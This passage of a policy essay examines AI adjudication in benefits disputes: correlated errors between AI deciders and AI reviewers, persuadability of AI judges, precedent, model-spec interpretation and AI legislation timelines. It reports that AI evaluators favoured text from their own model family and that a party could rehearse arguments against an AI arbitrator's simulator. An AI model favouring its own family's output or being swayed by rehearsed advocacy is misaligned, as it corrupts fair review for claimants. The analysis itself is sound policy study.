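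*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes a legal framework based on this advantage. An agency would keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, test results and versions. If an update changed the system enough to amend the rule it applied, the agency would have to go through a new legal process. Courts would defer to the agency only if it had audited the system against set standards. Because one evaluation can cover many decisions, the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions. The framework would have many uses of AI to cover. American federal agencies reported 3,611 in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact".

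The argument is persuasive for disputes that have a right answer, such as whether the agency added up payslips correctly. It is weaker where human experts disagree, because the 1,800 test cases would need agreed answers. The test cases must also resemble the real ones. If none of them involved the rare illness from the earlier example, the model could pass while getting 40% of claims involving that illness wrong.

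### Errors that the decider and the reviewer share

Appeals depend on the second adjudicator making different mistakes from the first, as two humans often do. An AI adjudicator reviewing another model's decision may repeat that model's mistakes, particularly if both come from the same developer or learned from the same official guidance.

Suppose an AI adjudicator hears all 30,000 of the invented agency's challenges and gets 90% of them right when its errors are independent of the first model's. If half of the 12,000 wrong decisions come from a fault that both systems share, such as counting student loans as income, the adjudicator will uphold all 6,000 of those.

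| | No shared faults | Half of the errors shared |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong decisions corrected | 10,800 | 5,400 |
| Wrong decisions upheld | 1,200 | 6,600 |
| Right decisions overturned | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Claimants who lose | 17,400 | 22,800 |
| Reversal rate | 42% | 24% |

The human tribunal corrects 8,000 wrong decisions in its 20,000 hearings. The AI adjudicator corrects well over 8,000 if it shares none of the first model's faults, but fewer than 8,000 if it shares more than about 26% of the errors. The agency would not notice the problem from its statistics, because shared faults lower the reversal rate from 42% to 24%, which makes the first model look more accurate.

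Bauer writes the chance of establishing that an AI has failed as:

θ = θ₀(1 − ξκ)

θ₀ is that chance when the checker is fully independent, ξ is how heavily the checker relies on the same underlying model, from 0 to 1, and κ is the share of AI errors that have a common cause. If θ₀ is 90% and κ is 60%, a checker built entirely on the same model has only a 36% chance of exposing a failure.

Adding more AI reviewers helps less than it seems to. If the errors of n reviewers have a correlation of ρ with one another (in this formula, ρ is not utilisation), averaging their votes is worth only as much as averaging this many independent ones:

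n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, nine reviewers are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them would be equivalent to more than two. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found this problem in panels of AI judges on general evaluation tasks, where majority voting did not reliably improve accuracy. Choosing models from different developers should reduce the correlation, but the close agreement between model families in *Generative Gap Filling* suggests that some would remain.

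A model may also favour text in its own style. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,245 profiles in 24 occupations, in which AI evaluators favoured job applications written by a model from their own family, whatever their quality. The bias ranged from 67% to 82%. An AI adjudicator might also favour reasons written by a related model, or appeals drafted with the same chatbot. But in *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026), a model that graded its own reports on sentencing data was slightly stricter overall than the human graders, so an agency would have to measure the bias in its own system.

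### Persuasion and manipulation

An adjudicator has to be open to argument, but a better advocate shouldn't be able to win with a worse case. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested 20 AI judges on 15 hard appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, all of which had divided the human judges. Four models, three of which also served as judges, wrote arguments for both sides. Suttle and Lillis paired the arguments at random, so each advocate should have won half the time if only the merits mattered.

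The stronger advocates typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and more than 90% of the time. The large commercial models were harder to sway than most judges. The stronger advocates' win rate was lowest when the judge was a small model with little reasoning, which may have been unable to tell a good argument from a bad one. The advantage was about the same whether or not the advocates had seen the arguments from the real case, which suggests it depended partly on how they presented the points.

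These were close cases, so the results don't prove that a model would get an easy case wrong. Human judges also respond to good advocates, but a party can't practise on them as it can on a model. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association released a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a simulated decision based on the same reasoning as its AI arbitrator. That could help someone with a hopeless case to settle early. It could also let a company try 50 versions of its argument and submit the one that wins. In a benefits dispute, the agency would have far more opportunities to do this than any claimant.

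### Decisions without an author

In a Quebec dispute, an arbitrator dismissed a clinic's C$1,225,000 claim against a health authority in August 2025 because it was filed too late. AI had invented every legal authority cited in the award. The arbitrator said he had reached the decision himself and then asked an AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. A Quebec judge annulled the award in April 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). The judge accepted that AI may assist an arbitrator, as a law clerk does, but held that the reasoning and the decision must remain the arbitrator's own.

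The ruling rests on an old principle that whoever decides a case must hear it. Barry Sookman (2026) explains that otherwise the litigant has not truly been heard. An AI adjudicator does read the whole file, unlike Cigna's doctors, but if it gets the case wrong, nobody can be disciplined for carelessness. By contrast, a California appeals court reprimanded a trial judge in March 2026 for signing an order without checking the citations, as Saxena (2026) reports in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*.

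An official responsible for the whole system could account for its error rate but would have much more trouble explaining a single ruling, because the model's written reasons may not be what produced its answer. Posner makes this criticism of AI judges, but also argues that human judges' published reasons often differ from their real ones. The objection that an AI ruling has no human author is strongest when a dispute depends on moral judgment, as is the case for a human hearing.

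### Whether a human final appeal is enough

The usual safeguard is to let people appeal to a human when an AI rules against them. Suppose the invented agency puts an AI adjudicator in front of its human tribunal, which can still hear 20,000 cases a year and decides them correctly. If the two AI systems share no faults, the adjudicator rules against 17,400 claimants, and the tribunal could hear all their appeals.

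If half of the errors are shared, 22,800 claimants lose, 6,600 of them wrongly. If all 22,800 appealed, the tribunal would be overloaded again and its backlog would grow by 2,800 cases a year. The adjudicator would still correct 5,400 wrong decisions and the tribunal about 5,800, for a total of about 11,200, compared with 8,000 under the present arrangement.

The larger danger is that people whom the adjudicator wrongly turns away will give up. For the combined system to correct more than 8,000 wrong decisions, at least 39% of these people would have to appeal a second time. Patients and doctors appealed only 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2024. People who have already appealed once are presumably more determined, but they have also lost twice. If only 11.5% persisted, the combined system would correct about 6,200 wrong decisions, fewer than the slow human tribunal corrects alone.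 Sending every losing appeal to the tribunal automatically, as Medicare Advantage does when a plan upholds its own denial, would solve that problem but overload the tribunal.

A free adjudicator that answers within a day could also attract more challenges, some of which would reach the human tribunal on appeal. If challenges tripled to 90,000 with the same mix, about 68,000 people would lose, and the tribunal would fall behind if more than 29% of them appealed.

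A human appeal is a good remedy for shared errors only if the tribunal members consider the case afresh. If they read the AI's ruling first, they would be as tempted to agree with it as a person asked to sign it off. They could record a provisional view of the evidence before reading the ruling, but this would take longer, so they could hear fewer cases.

Appeals are less effective against manipulation. A claimant who wins with a misleading argument won't appeal, so the agency would have to notice the problem and appeal itself. The tribunal could instead use some of its time to review a random sample of the adjudicator's rulings, including uncontested ones. It would then also find shared faults in the cases of people who had given up. Human appeals supply the missing author only for the cases that reach them.

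Robodebt's victims had the right to appeal to a human throughout the scheme. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that income averaging could not by itself prove a debt. The department did not appeal the ruling or apply it to anyone else, and it kept raising debts the same way for more than two and a half years.

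## Precedent and rules: deciding many cases at once

Terry Carney ruled on a question that hundreds of thousands of Robodebt cases had in common, but rulings at that level of the tribunal did not bind the department in other people's cases. If his ruling had been binding, the department would have had to abandon income averaging or persuade a court that he was wrong. A binding ruling can apply to any number of people, so even a slow body can govern a fast system.

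### When a rule is worth its cost

Legislators can settle a question in advance with a rule, such as "a claimant who was in hospital had good cause to miss an appointment", or they can enact a standard, such as "good cause", and leave officials and tribunals to work out what it means. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the costs. A rule typically costs more to create, because legislators have to study the question and choose an answer. A standard tends to cost more to use, because each claimant has to guess what it requires and each adjudicator has to decide. These interpretation costs recur every time the question comes up, while a rule is created only once, so a rule becomes more worthwhile the more often a situation arises.

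If settling a question costs F, and doing so cuts the cost of each case from h to a, the rule pays for itself over n cases when:

n(h − a) > F

The same arithmetic applies to precedent. Suppose the invented tribunal spends as much time on a leading case, with full argument and detailed reasons, as on 50 ordinary hearings. If it can then decide similar cases in a tenth of the usual time, each one saves 0.9 of a hearing, and the tribunal recovers the time spent on the leading case after 56 similar cases.

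Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to comply with the law if they can easily find out what it requires before they act. An agency that knows student loans don't count as income can correct its model before the next decision, whereas an agency working from a vague standard may learn what the standard requires only after a tribunal has overturned thousands of decisions.

Kaplow treats the amount of detail in a law as a separate choice from when its content is decided. A rule can have 40 exceptions, and a standard can be very simple. Rules therefore don't have to be crude, though critics often object that they catch some people they shouldn't and miss others. Software makes detailed rules more attractive, because a computer that has the facts can check 40 exceptions almost as quickly as two.

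### Twenty leading cases

Suppose 18,000 of the invented tribunal's 30,000 yearly challenges fall into 20 recurring types, with 900 in each, and each of the other 12,000 depends on facts about a single claimant.

| Work in the first year | Cost in ordinary hearings |
|---|---:|
| 20 leading cases, at 50 each | 1,000 |
| 18,000 recurring challenges, at 0.1 each | 1,800 |
| 12,000 other challenges, heard in full | 12,000 |
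| Total | 14,800 |

The tribunal has time for 20,000 hearings, so it could decide every challenge and use the remaining 5,200 to reduce its backlog. In later years, the same precedents would reduce the number of hearings needed to 13,800.

These figures favor precedent. The next table shows how far each assumption can change on its own before the first year's work exceeds 20,000 hearings.

| Assumption | In the example | The plan fails at |
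|---|---:|---:|
| Recurring challenges | 18,000 | fewer than about 12,200 |
| Cost of applying a precedent | 10% of a hearing | more than about 39% |
| Leading cases needed | 20 | more than 124 |
| Recurring challenges that turn out to need a full hearing | none | more than about 32% |

Smaller errors can add up. If only 15,000 challenges recurred, a fifth of them needed a full hearing, and applying a precedent to each of the rest took 20% of the usual time, the total would be 21,400. The tribunal would still be overloaded, though much less than before.

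Precedent could do even more outside the tribunal. If the agency corrected its model after each leading case, most of the 18,000 recurring challenges would stop arriving. The agency could also reopen old decisions. If half of the 38,000 wrong decisions that nobody contests each year came from the same 20 faults, reopening them would help 19,000 people, while a tribunal that heard all 30,000 challenges would help only 12,000.

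### How precedents age

Landes and Posner (1976), in *Legal Precedent*, describe precedents as a stock of capital, like a factory's machines. Courts add to the stock by deciding new cases, while older decisions lose their value:

L(t) = I(t − 1) + (1 − δ)L(t − 1)

L(t) is the stock in year t, I(t − 1) is the number of precedents created the year before, and δ is the share of the stock that becomes obsolete each year. A ruling about a collision between horse-drawn wagons is less useful once people drive cars. Landes and Posner expected narrow precedents to become obsolete faster than broad ones. A ruling that railways must station a flagman at certain crossings will probably become obsolete sooner than a general principle about liability for accidents.

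They estimated δ, the rate at which precedents become obsolete, from the ages of the cases that American federal courts cited in the mid-1970s, adjusting for the number of opinions courts had issued in each earlier year. Most of the rates were between 2% and 7% a year. The rate was about 33% for appeals court rulings on civil rights, a field where Congress had been passing new laws. Half of a stock of precedents becomes obsolete in about 14 years at a rate of 5%, and in about two years at 33%.

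*The Citation and Depreciation of US Supreme Court Precedent*, a later study, found a faster decline. Between a Supreme Court decision's first and 20th years, the Court's rate of citing it fell by about 81% and the appeals courts' rate by about 85%, equivalent to 8% to 10% a year. Citations are an imperfect measure, however. Landes and Posner note that a precedent so clear that nobody litigates the question again might never be cited in a later judgment, although they think such cases are rare.

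Ageing at these rates would add little to the hypothetical tribunal's workload. At 5% a year, it would have to replace one of its 20 leading cases each year, and at 33% about seven, which would take 350 hearings. The plan would fail only if the tribunal had to replace all 20 more than about six times a year.

A tribunal that wants its precedents to last should rule on what the law requires of any model. A ruling that student loans aren't income applies to every version of an agency's software. But the agency may update its model every few weeks, and a finding that one version misreads a certain employer's payslips is useless once the agency replaces that version.

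### The American disability grid

American disability benefits show how a rule can replace part of a hearing. Claimants who are too ill or impaired to do their old job can still be denied benefits if they could do another job that exists in significant numbers. The Social Security Administration used to have vocational experts testify about this at hearings, but their testimony about similar claimants was inconsistent. In 1978 the agency replaced much of that testimony with the grid, a set of tables showing whether enough suitable jobs exist for each combination of physical ability, age, education and work experience.

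Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid, applied for benefits in 1979 because of a back condition and high blood pressure. The judge at her hearing found that she could still do light work, looked up her age, education and experience in the grid, and ruled that she was not disabled. A federal appeals court sided with Campbell because the agency had not named particular jobs she could do.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983) and upheld the grid. Campbell was entitled to a hearing on what she could do, because that depended on her own circumstances. But the agency could settle once, by regulation, which jobs existed in the national economy, because the answer was the same for everyone. The Court had drawn much the same distinction in the two Denver tax cases. It also relied in *Campbell* on the fact that claimants could present evidence that the grid did not fit them.

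Under the agency's rules, the grid can't settle a claim that depends only on something other than strength, such as a mental illness, and such claims are often the hardest. Its information is also old, since the Labor Department last revised its dictionary of occupations in 1991. The grid didn't end the queues either, because it covers only the last step of a long assessment. In early 2017 more than a million people were waiting for a disability hearing. This is a reason to doubt that applying a precedent in the invented tribunal would take only a tenth of a hearing, because somebody still has to examine the claimant's condition if it is in dispute.

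### Pilot judgments in Strasbourg

The pilot judgment is the European Court of Human Rights' main tool for handling its many cases on settled issues. When many people complain about the same failing in one country, the Court picks one or a few of the cases, rules on the underlying problem and tells the government to fix it for everyone. It can put the other cases on hold in the meantime.

The first pilot judgment, *Broniowski v. Poland* (2004), concerned families who had lost property east of the Bug River when Poland's borders moved after the Second World War. Poland had promised them compensation but made it almost impossible to obtain. Nearly 80,000 people were in this position. In 2005 Poland passed a law that offered them 20% of the property's value, and the Court accepted the scheme and closed the remaining cases in 2008. Polish officials processed the claims, which were far too many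 for the judges in Strasbourg to hear.

In *Ivanov v. Ukraine* (2009), the Court tried the same approach with people who had won money from the state in Ukrainian courts and never received it. It gave the government a year to create an effective remedy, but the government did not, and thousands more people applied to the Court. The Court went back to deciding their cases in large batches, but new ones kept coming.

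In *Burmych v. Ukraine* (2017), the Court voted ten to seven to remove the whole group from its list, including 12,143 other pending applications. It passed them to the Committee of Ministers, the body of government representatives that supervises compliance with its judgments. The majority reasoned that the cases raised no new legal question and that the real problem was Ukraine's failure to carry out the 2009 ruling. The dissenting judges objected that the Court was abandoning people whose rights it was supposed to protect. The usual statistics would count the 12,143 cases as cleared, although none of those applicants received any money as a result of the decision.

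Poland lost *Broniowski* and Ukraine lost *Ivanov*, and the legal reasoning in *Ivanov* was no weaker. The outcomes differed because Poland set up and paid for a compensation scheme. A pilot judgment moves the work from a court to a government, so it fails if the government won't do the work or can't afford to.

A government can also obey a ruling in one case and ignore it in the rest. In the early 1980s the Social Security Administration refused to apply some appeals court rulings to anyone except the person who had won, a policy called nonacquiescence. Only claimants who could take their cases to court benefited from the law as the judges had stated it. If the invented agency did the same, the tribunal could still decide 18,000 recurring challenges with little work, but people would have to keep bringing them every year, and mistakes that nobody contested would stand.

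### What Meta does with Oversight Board rulings

The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes a 2026 case in which the Board ordered Meta to remove an AI-generated video that bullied a young Muslim woman. The video was one of a viral series of similar posts across social media. Meta has agreed to treat identical posts in the same context alike where that is technically feasible, but a post with a different woman's face isn't identical. The Board decides so few cases a year that it can affect such posts mainly through its non-binding recommendations about Meta's policies.

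Meta published a progress list covering 89 of these recommendations in the second half of 2025.

| Status according to Meta | Recommendations |
|---|---:|
| Complete | 21 |
| In progress | 49 |
| Long term | 17 |
| No further updates | 2 |

Meta sometimes marks a recommendation "complete" after implementing only part of it. The list includes eight completed recommendations about transparency, all of which Meta had committed to implementing only in part. One concerned researchers who lost access to CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts. The Board wanted Meta to give them access to CrowdTangle's replacement within three weeks of applying. It asked for a list of the former users and evidence that at least 75% had received access on time. Meta declined to supply the list, citing privacy. It described improvements to its application process and marked the recommendation complete.

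The Board also recommended that Meta give government requests to remove health misinformation their own section in its enforcement reports. Meta pointed to its existing reports and marked that recommendation complete too. It may have had good reasons for both choices, but a company that judges its own compliance can count a partial response as complete.

Some recommendations have had measurable effects. After advice from the Board, Meta gave users more specific notices when it removed their posts after a government reported that the posts broke local law. Turner reports that over one year notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram, and were approaching 100% for content restricted under local law. People who receive a notice can decide whether to appeal, so this change could help far more users than the Board hears from.

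The Board has also begun to consider suspended accounts, which caused more eligible disputes than anything else at Appeals Centre Europe. A Board member said in Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* (2025) that Meta would refer a first case in January 2026, which the Board would use to explore how to handle similar ones. If the Board used one account to set out what evidence Meta must keep and disclose, the ruling could help thousands of people whose suspensions nobody can currently review, though these evidence requirements would probably be only a recommendation.

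### One model, one policy

Precedents usually spread slowly through an organisation of people, because officials have to hear about a ruling, understand it and change their habits, and some never do. The invented agency makes all its first decisions with one model, so it could apply a correction to every new claim from the day it installed the change. Before that, it could run the altered model on 10,000 old files and check which outcomes changed, which would reveal a bad side effect before it harmed anyone.

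Mistakes can spread in the same way. Suppose the tribunal has a 5% chance of getting any case wrong. If it heard the 18,000 recurring challenges separately, it would make about 900 mistakes, scattered across all 20 types. If it decided them through 20 leading cases, each with a 5% chance of error, the average number of mistakes would still be 900, but there would be a 36% chance of no mistakes and a 64% chance that at least one whole type, 900 people a year, would be decided wrongly. If the agency then built the wrong ruling into its model, the mistake would also affect people who never appeal.

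Extra care over the leading cases should bring that risk below 5%, and it is much easier to undo one wrong precedent than to find 900 unrelated mistakes. But a wrong precedent may take longer to notice. When human officials disagree about student loans, lawyers can tell from the inconsistency that the question is open. A single model treats everyone the same way, so there may be no inconsistency for lawyers to find.

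### Writing rules and precedents for AI models

An engineer can delete the line of code that makes an ordinary program count student loans as income. If the agency uses a language model instead, the policy may consist of written instructions and the effects of training, and the model has to interpret a new ruling before applying it.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) argues that a model is much like a judge, with training data in the role of precedent. Both have to extend patterns from old cases to new ones, and both need values to choose between extensions that fit the old cases equally well. The comparison helps in thinking about how to guide a model, but it has a serious weakness. Precedent can oblige judges to follow a decision they think is wrong, and they normally have to explain in public why it applies. Training data influences a model, but a claimant has no equivalent way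 to check which example led to the result.

Developers can guide a model with general principles or with examples. The best-known method based on principles is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles, and developers train it on the results. But models interpret the same principles differently. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and asked five other models whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two, including a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85% of the conversations.

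He and colleagues then tried two remedies borrowed from law. One was to tell the models how to read a rule, for example broadly or narrowly, as courts do with their principles of interpretation. This generally made the models more consistent, although the benefit depended on the rule. The other was to rewrite the rule itself. They had one model judge each conversation under 12 different methods of interpretation and measured the disagreement as:

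D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

P(y) is the share of the 12 readings that give the answer y. D is zero when all 12 agree and rises as they split more evenly. With base-2 logarithms, D is about 0.41 when one reading differs from the other 11. A second model proposed small changes to the wording, and He and colleagues kept those that reduced D.

| What the rule concerns | Average D before | Average D after |
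|---|---:|---:|
| Torture and cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family and property | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and religion | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks to humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Small edits achieved this, but they can also change what a rule requires. The original rule on torture required the model to "discourage and oppose" it, and the new one requires the model not to "promote or condone" it. A reply that never mentions torture plainly satisfies the second version but arguably not the first. Most of the seven people who checked the final versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But as He and colleagues acknowledge, consistent judgments may not match what the rule's author intended. For example, if all 12 readings counted student loans as income, D would be zero whether or not the rule's author meant to include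 them.

Even a long and detailed set of rules leaves gaps. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values. In one, someone about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve models from four companies gave substantially different responses to more than 70,000 of the requests.

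Zhang and colleagues also checked five OpenAI models against the detailed specification that OpenAI publishes for them. All five broke the specification in 0.7% of the scenarios where they largely agreed with one another, and in 9.7% of those where they strongly disagreed. If five models behave differently and all of them break the rules, the rules may contradict each other, and Zhang and colleagues found such contradictions when they read the cases. The three models that judged compliance also disagreed often, with an agreement score of 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study tested 2025 models on requests designed to be difficult, so the figures don't show how often today's models break their rules in ordinary use.

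To help a tribunal find its leading cases, the agency could run several models on the same appeals and send the tribunal those on which the models disagreed most. This would reveal unclear rules before thousands of people had to contest them. It would miss any error that the models shared, so the tribunal would still need appeals and random audits.

The alternative is to guide models with decided cases. *Case Repositories* (2023) proposes that experts, members of the public and language models together assemble a collection of precedents to supplement general principles. Chen and Zhang (2023) tested a similar idea in *Case Law Grounding*. Their system finds past cases with similar wording, a person or a model marks which of them are true precedents, and the outcomes of those precedents determine the new decision.

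Chen and Zhang compared decisions bound by precedent with decisions based on written guidelines. People or language models decided whether to keep or remove Reddit comments from three communities, and rated toxicity for two demographic groups. Binding precedents did better for four of the five groups, by 16 to 23 percentage points when people decided and 21 to 33 points when language models did. The human participants also gave their own final answers after looking at the precedents, without being bound by them, and those answers were not significantly better than the guideline-based decisions for any group.

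That result supports using precedent rather than examples, but it comes from questions of taste and community norms, where being right means agreeing with the group. Benefits law is different because a long line of past decisions can be wrong, as it was under Robodebt. A tribunal that used binding precedents would need a way to overrule them.

### Deciding which cases are similar

Precedent saves work only if cases are sorted correctly. Chen and Zhang find candidates with text embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings are close together. Two appeals may be identical except that one claimant received a student loan and the other a grant. An embedding would probably place them close together, although the law might treat them differently. Appeals drafted with the same chatbot may also look alike even when their facts differ, and a chatbot could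 imitate the wording of an appeal that won.

Chen and Zhang's second step, in which somebody checks whether each past case applies, is meant to catch these mistakes. The check takes time, and a hurried checker may accept the computer's match. The invented tribunal could also notify claimants of the precedent it intends to apply and let them argue that their case is different, much as the Supreme Court expected for the disability grid. People without lawyers might not recognise which fact makes their case different, so the notice should list the facts that mattered in the leading case. If more than about 32% of the recurring claimants needed a full hearing as a result, the tribunal would be overloaded again.

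The case that becomes the precedent may also be a poor guide to the rest. Suppose 300 of the 900 student-loan challenges are really about grants. If the tribunal chose a loan case and applied the ruling to everyone, it could decide 300 cases wrongly. If it first read ten challenges drawn at random, the chance of seeing no grant cases would be under 2%. But if only 5% of the group had some other feature, a sample of ten would include no cases with it about 60% of the time.

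The agency has reason to influence which case becomes the precedent. It appears before the tribunal thousands of times, so it can concede appeals that might produce an unfavourable ruling and fight those it expects to win. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her Robodebt in the Federal Court of Australia, and the government cancelled the debt before the court could rule on whether the scheme was lawful. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, brought the case that led to the government's concession that November. A tribunal could prevent this by choosing its own leading cases and continuing to a ruling even if the agency pays the claimant.

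### Delay

A precedent can't guide later cases until a court sets it. *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) describes how slowly American courts have dealt with whether a company may train AI on copyrighted text without permission, a question that was obvious by late 2022. By one count, AI companies had faced 105 copyright lawsuits. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. By May 2026 the case had more than 1,300 docket entries and was nowhere near a final ruling in the trial court, and an appeal would probably follow.

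Wilf-Townsend argues that the delay also affects who wins. While the courts deliberated, companies invested heavily, assuming that such training is lawful, and few judges will want to upset a major industry over a question that could reasonably go either way. In other fields, delay may hold AI back. A hospital that can't tell who would be liable for a model's mistake may decide not to use one. Wilf-Townsend suggests that legislators rely more on agency rules and clear safe harbours, and that judges give more weight to speed when they decide how much evidence to gather.

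The copyright case against ROSS Intelligence supports Wilf-Townsend's complaint about delay. ROSS used summaries of court cases from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a rival search tool. Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, sued in 2020, and ROSS closed early the next year. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the copying was not fair use, the exception to copyright that AI companies rely on. But the court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, so after more than six years it was still unsettled whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use. The ruling is only weak evidence against Wilf-Townsend's prediction about judges, because ROSS had closed years earlier and a decision against it put little investment at risk.

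A tribunal can limit the damage from delay by holding similar cases until it has decided the leading one. If the invented tribunal took a year to decide its 20 leading cases, during that year it could also hear all 12,000 individual challenges and 7,000 of the recurring ones. It would hold the other 11,000 until the second year, when it could decide them all in the time 1,100 hearings take. The backlog would then disappear, but many of those 11,000 people would have waited a year or more for a decision, some without the benefits they were living on.

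## Legislatures, ethics boards and citizens' assemblies

A court can settle a general question only when somebody brings a case that raises it, whereas a legislature can act before any dispute arises and bind everyone at once. But a legislature passes so few laws that it has to choose carefully which questions to take up.

A parliament would achieve more with one clause requiring the invented agency to apply the tribunal's leading-case rulings to everyone than with a separate clause for each of the 20 recurring faults in the agency's model. The tribunal can already correct those faults through leading cases, and the single clause would also cover faults that nobody has found yet. It would apply thousands of times a year, and Kaplow's analysis favours settling a question in advance when it arises that often.

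Lawmakers are also the right people to decide how bad one kind of mistake is compared with another. Suppose the model estimates the probability, p, that a claimant is eligible. If refusing an eligible person is r times as bad as paying an ineligible one, the agency should pay when:

p > 1/(1 + r)

If refusing an eligible person is as bad as paying an ineligible one, the agency should pay anyone with more than a 50% chance of being eligible. If a wrongful refusal is four times as bad, it should pay anyone above 20%. Engineers can't work out from data how much worse a wrongful refusal is, because that is a moral and political judgment. The choice affects every borderline case among the agency's million decisions. These thresholds assume that the model's probabilities are accurate, which auditors would have to check.

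### How long three AI laws took

The EU's AI Act regulates AI according to the risk of each use. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are much narrower and mainly require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

| Law | Proposed | Signed or published | Takes effect | Months from proposal to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| EU AI Act: prohibited uses | April 2021 | July 2024 | February 2025 | 45 |
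| EU AI Act: high-risk uses, such as benefits decisions | April 2021 | July 2024 | December 2027 | 79 |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |

California's 12 months leave out an earlier attempt. The same senator had introduced a more sweeping bill, SB 1047, in February 2024 (Tech Policy Press, *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*), but the governor vetoed it. Counting from that bill, California took about 23 months.

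Debate accounts for little of the delay in New York. Both houses passed the RAISE Act 99 days after its introduction, but Plural Policy's *S 6953* shows that the bill did not reach the governor for another six months. The governor signed it that December after negotiating changes, which became law in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reports that the state's new AI oversight office got its first full-time employee in September, little more than three months before developers' duties begin.

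In Europe, much of the later delay came from technical standards. A company that follows the official standards for high-risk AI is legally presumed to comply with the Act. In May 2023, the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The missing standards were one of the official reasons for postponing the high-risk duties.

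The postponement took about eight months. The Commission proposed the amending law in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. European lawmakers can evidently act quickly when a deadline is close and the change is fairly simple. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who thinks its demands are reasonable could also object to the delay, because people affected by those systems must wait 16 months longer for its protection.

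Some of the delay in passing the AI Act was useful. The Commission wrote its proposal more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, later added a chapter on general-purpose models. If they had passed the original text within a year, they would soon have had to amend it.

### Delegated rules, review dates and sunset clauses

A legislature can let a regulator update parts of a law, which is called delegated rule-making. The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, and the European Commission can modify or remove uses, or add one within those areas if it is at least as risky as those already listed. Under the Act's *Article 97*, the Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, or six if either asks for longer. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make these changes. The Commission can therefore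 bring a new kind of benefits software under the Act far sooner than lawmakers could pass another AI Act.

The Commission can't add a prohibited use or a ninth area this way. This division of labour is sensible because banning a technology is a larger political choice than deciding that one more use resembles those already on a list.

New York's office can write regulations, including new reporting requirements. California gave its regulators less freedom. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covers, but lawmakers removed that power, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Instead, the state's technology department must recommend updated definitions to the legislature every year, starting on 1 January 2027. Both states define a frontier model partly by whether its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If developers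 learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, California's law will not cover those models until the legislature amends it.

A review date requires someone to check whether a law still works, but doesn't require anyone to change it. The European Commission must review the AI Act's lists of prohibited and high-risk uses every year. Its first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), examined 3,791 AI incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025. The Commission selected about 30% for closer analysis and identified a possible gap concerning AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

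On most other questions, the Commission and the national governments it consulted thought it was too early to judge. The bans had applied for just over a year, nobody could yet enforce them, and the high-risk duties had not started. Annual reviews of a law that hardly anyone has applied will mostly reach the same conclusion. This review also came out almost a year after the last incident it covered.

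A simple model shows how often a review is worthwhile. Suppose a rule becomes less suitable as technology changes, so that each year without an update adds h wrong decisions a year. A review every T years does as much harm, through its cost, as F wrong decisions, and an update takes effect L years after the review. The average yearly cost is:

F/T + h(T/2 + L)

This is lowest when T = √(2F/h). If h is 400 and F is 800, the best interval is two years. Reviewing every year or every four years would be equivalent to making 200 more wrong decisions a year. A three-year delay before an update takes effect adds 1,200 wrong decisions a year, while a six-month delay adds 200, so the delay matters more than the exact interval. A legislature in this position would gain more by delegating the updates than by ordering more frequent reviews.

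A sunset clause goes further than a review date, because the law expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill for a five-year moratorium on toys that contain chatbots, according to City & State (2026). A fixed term suits this measure because the toys, and the evidence about how they affect children, may be very different in five years. The European Commission's delegated powers also last five years, but they renew automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

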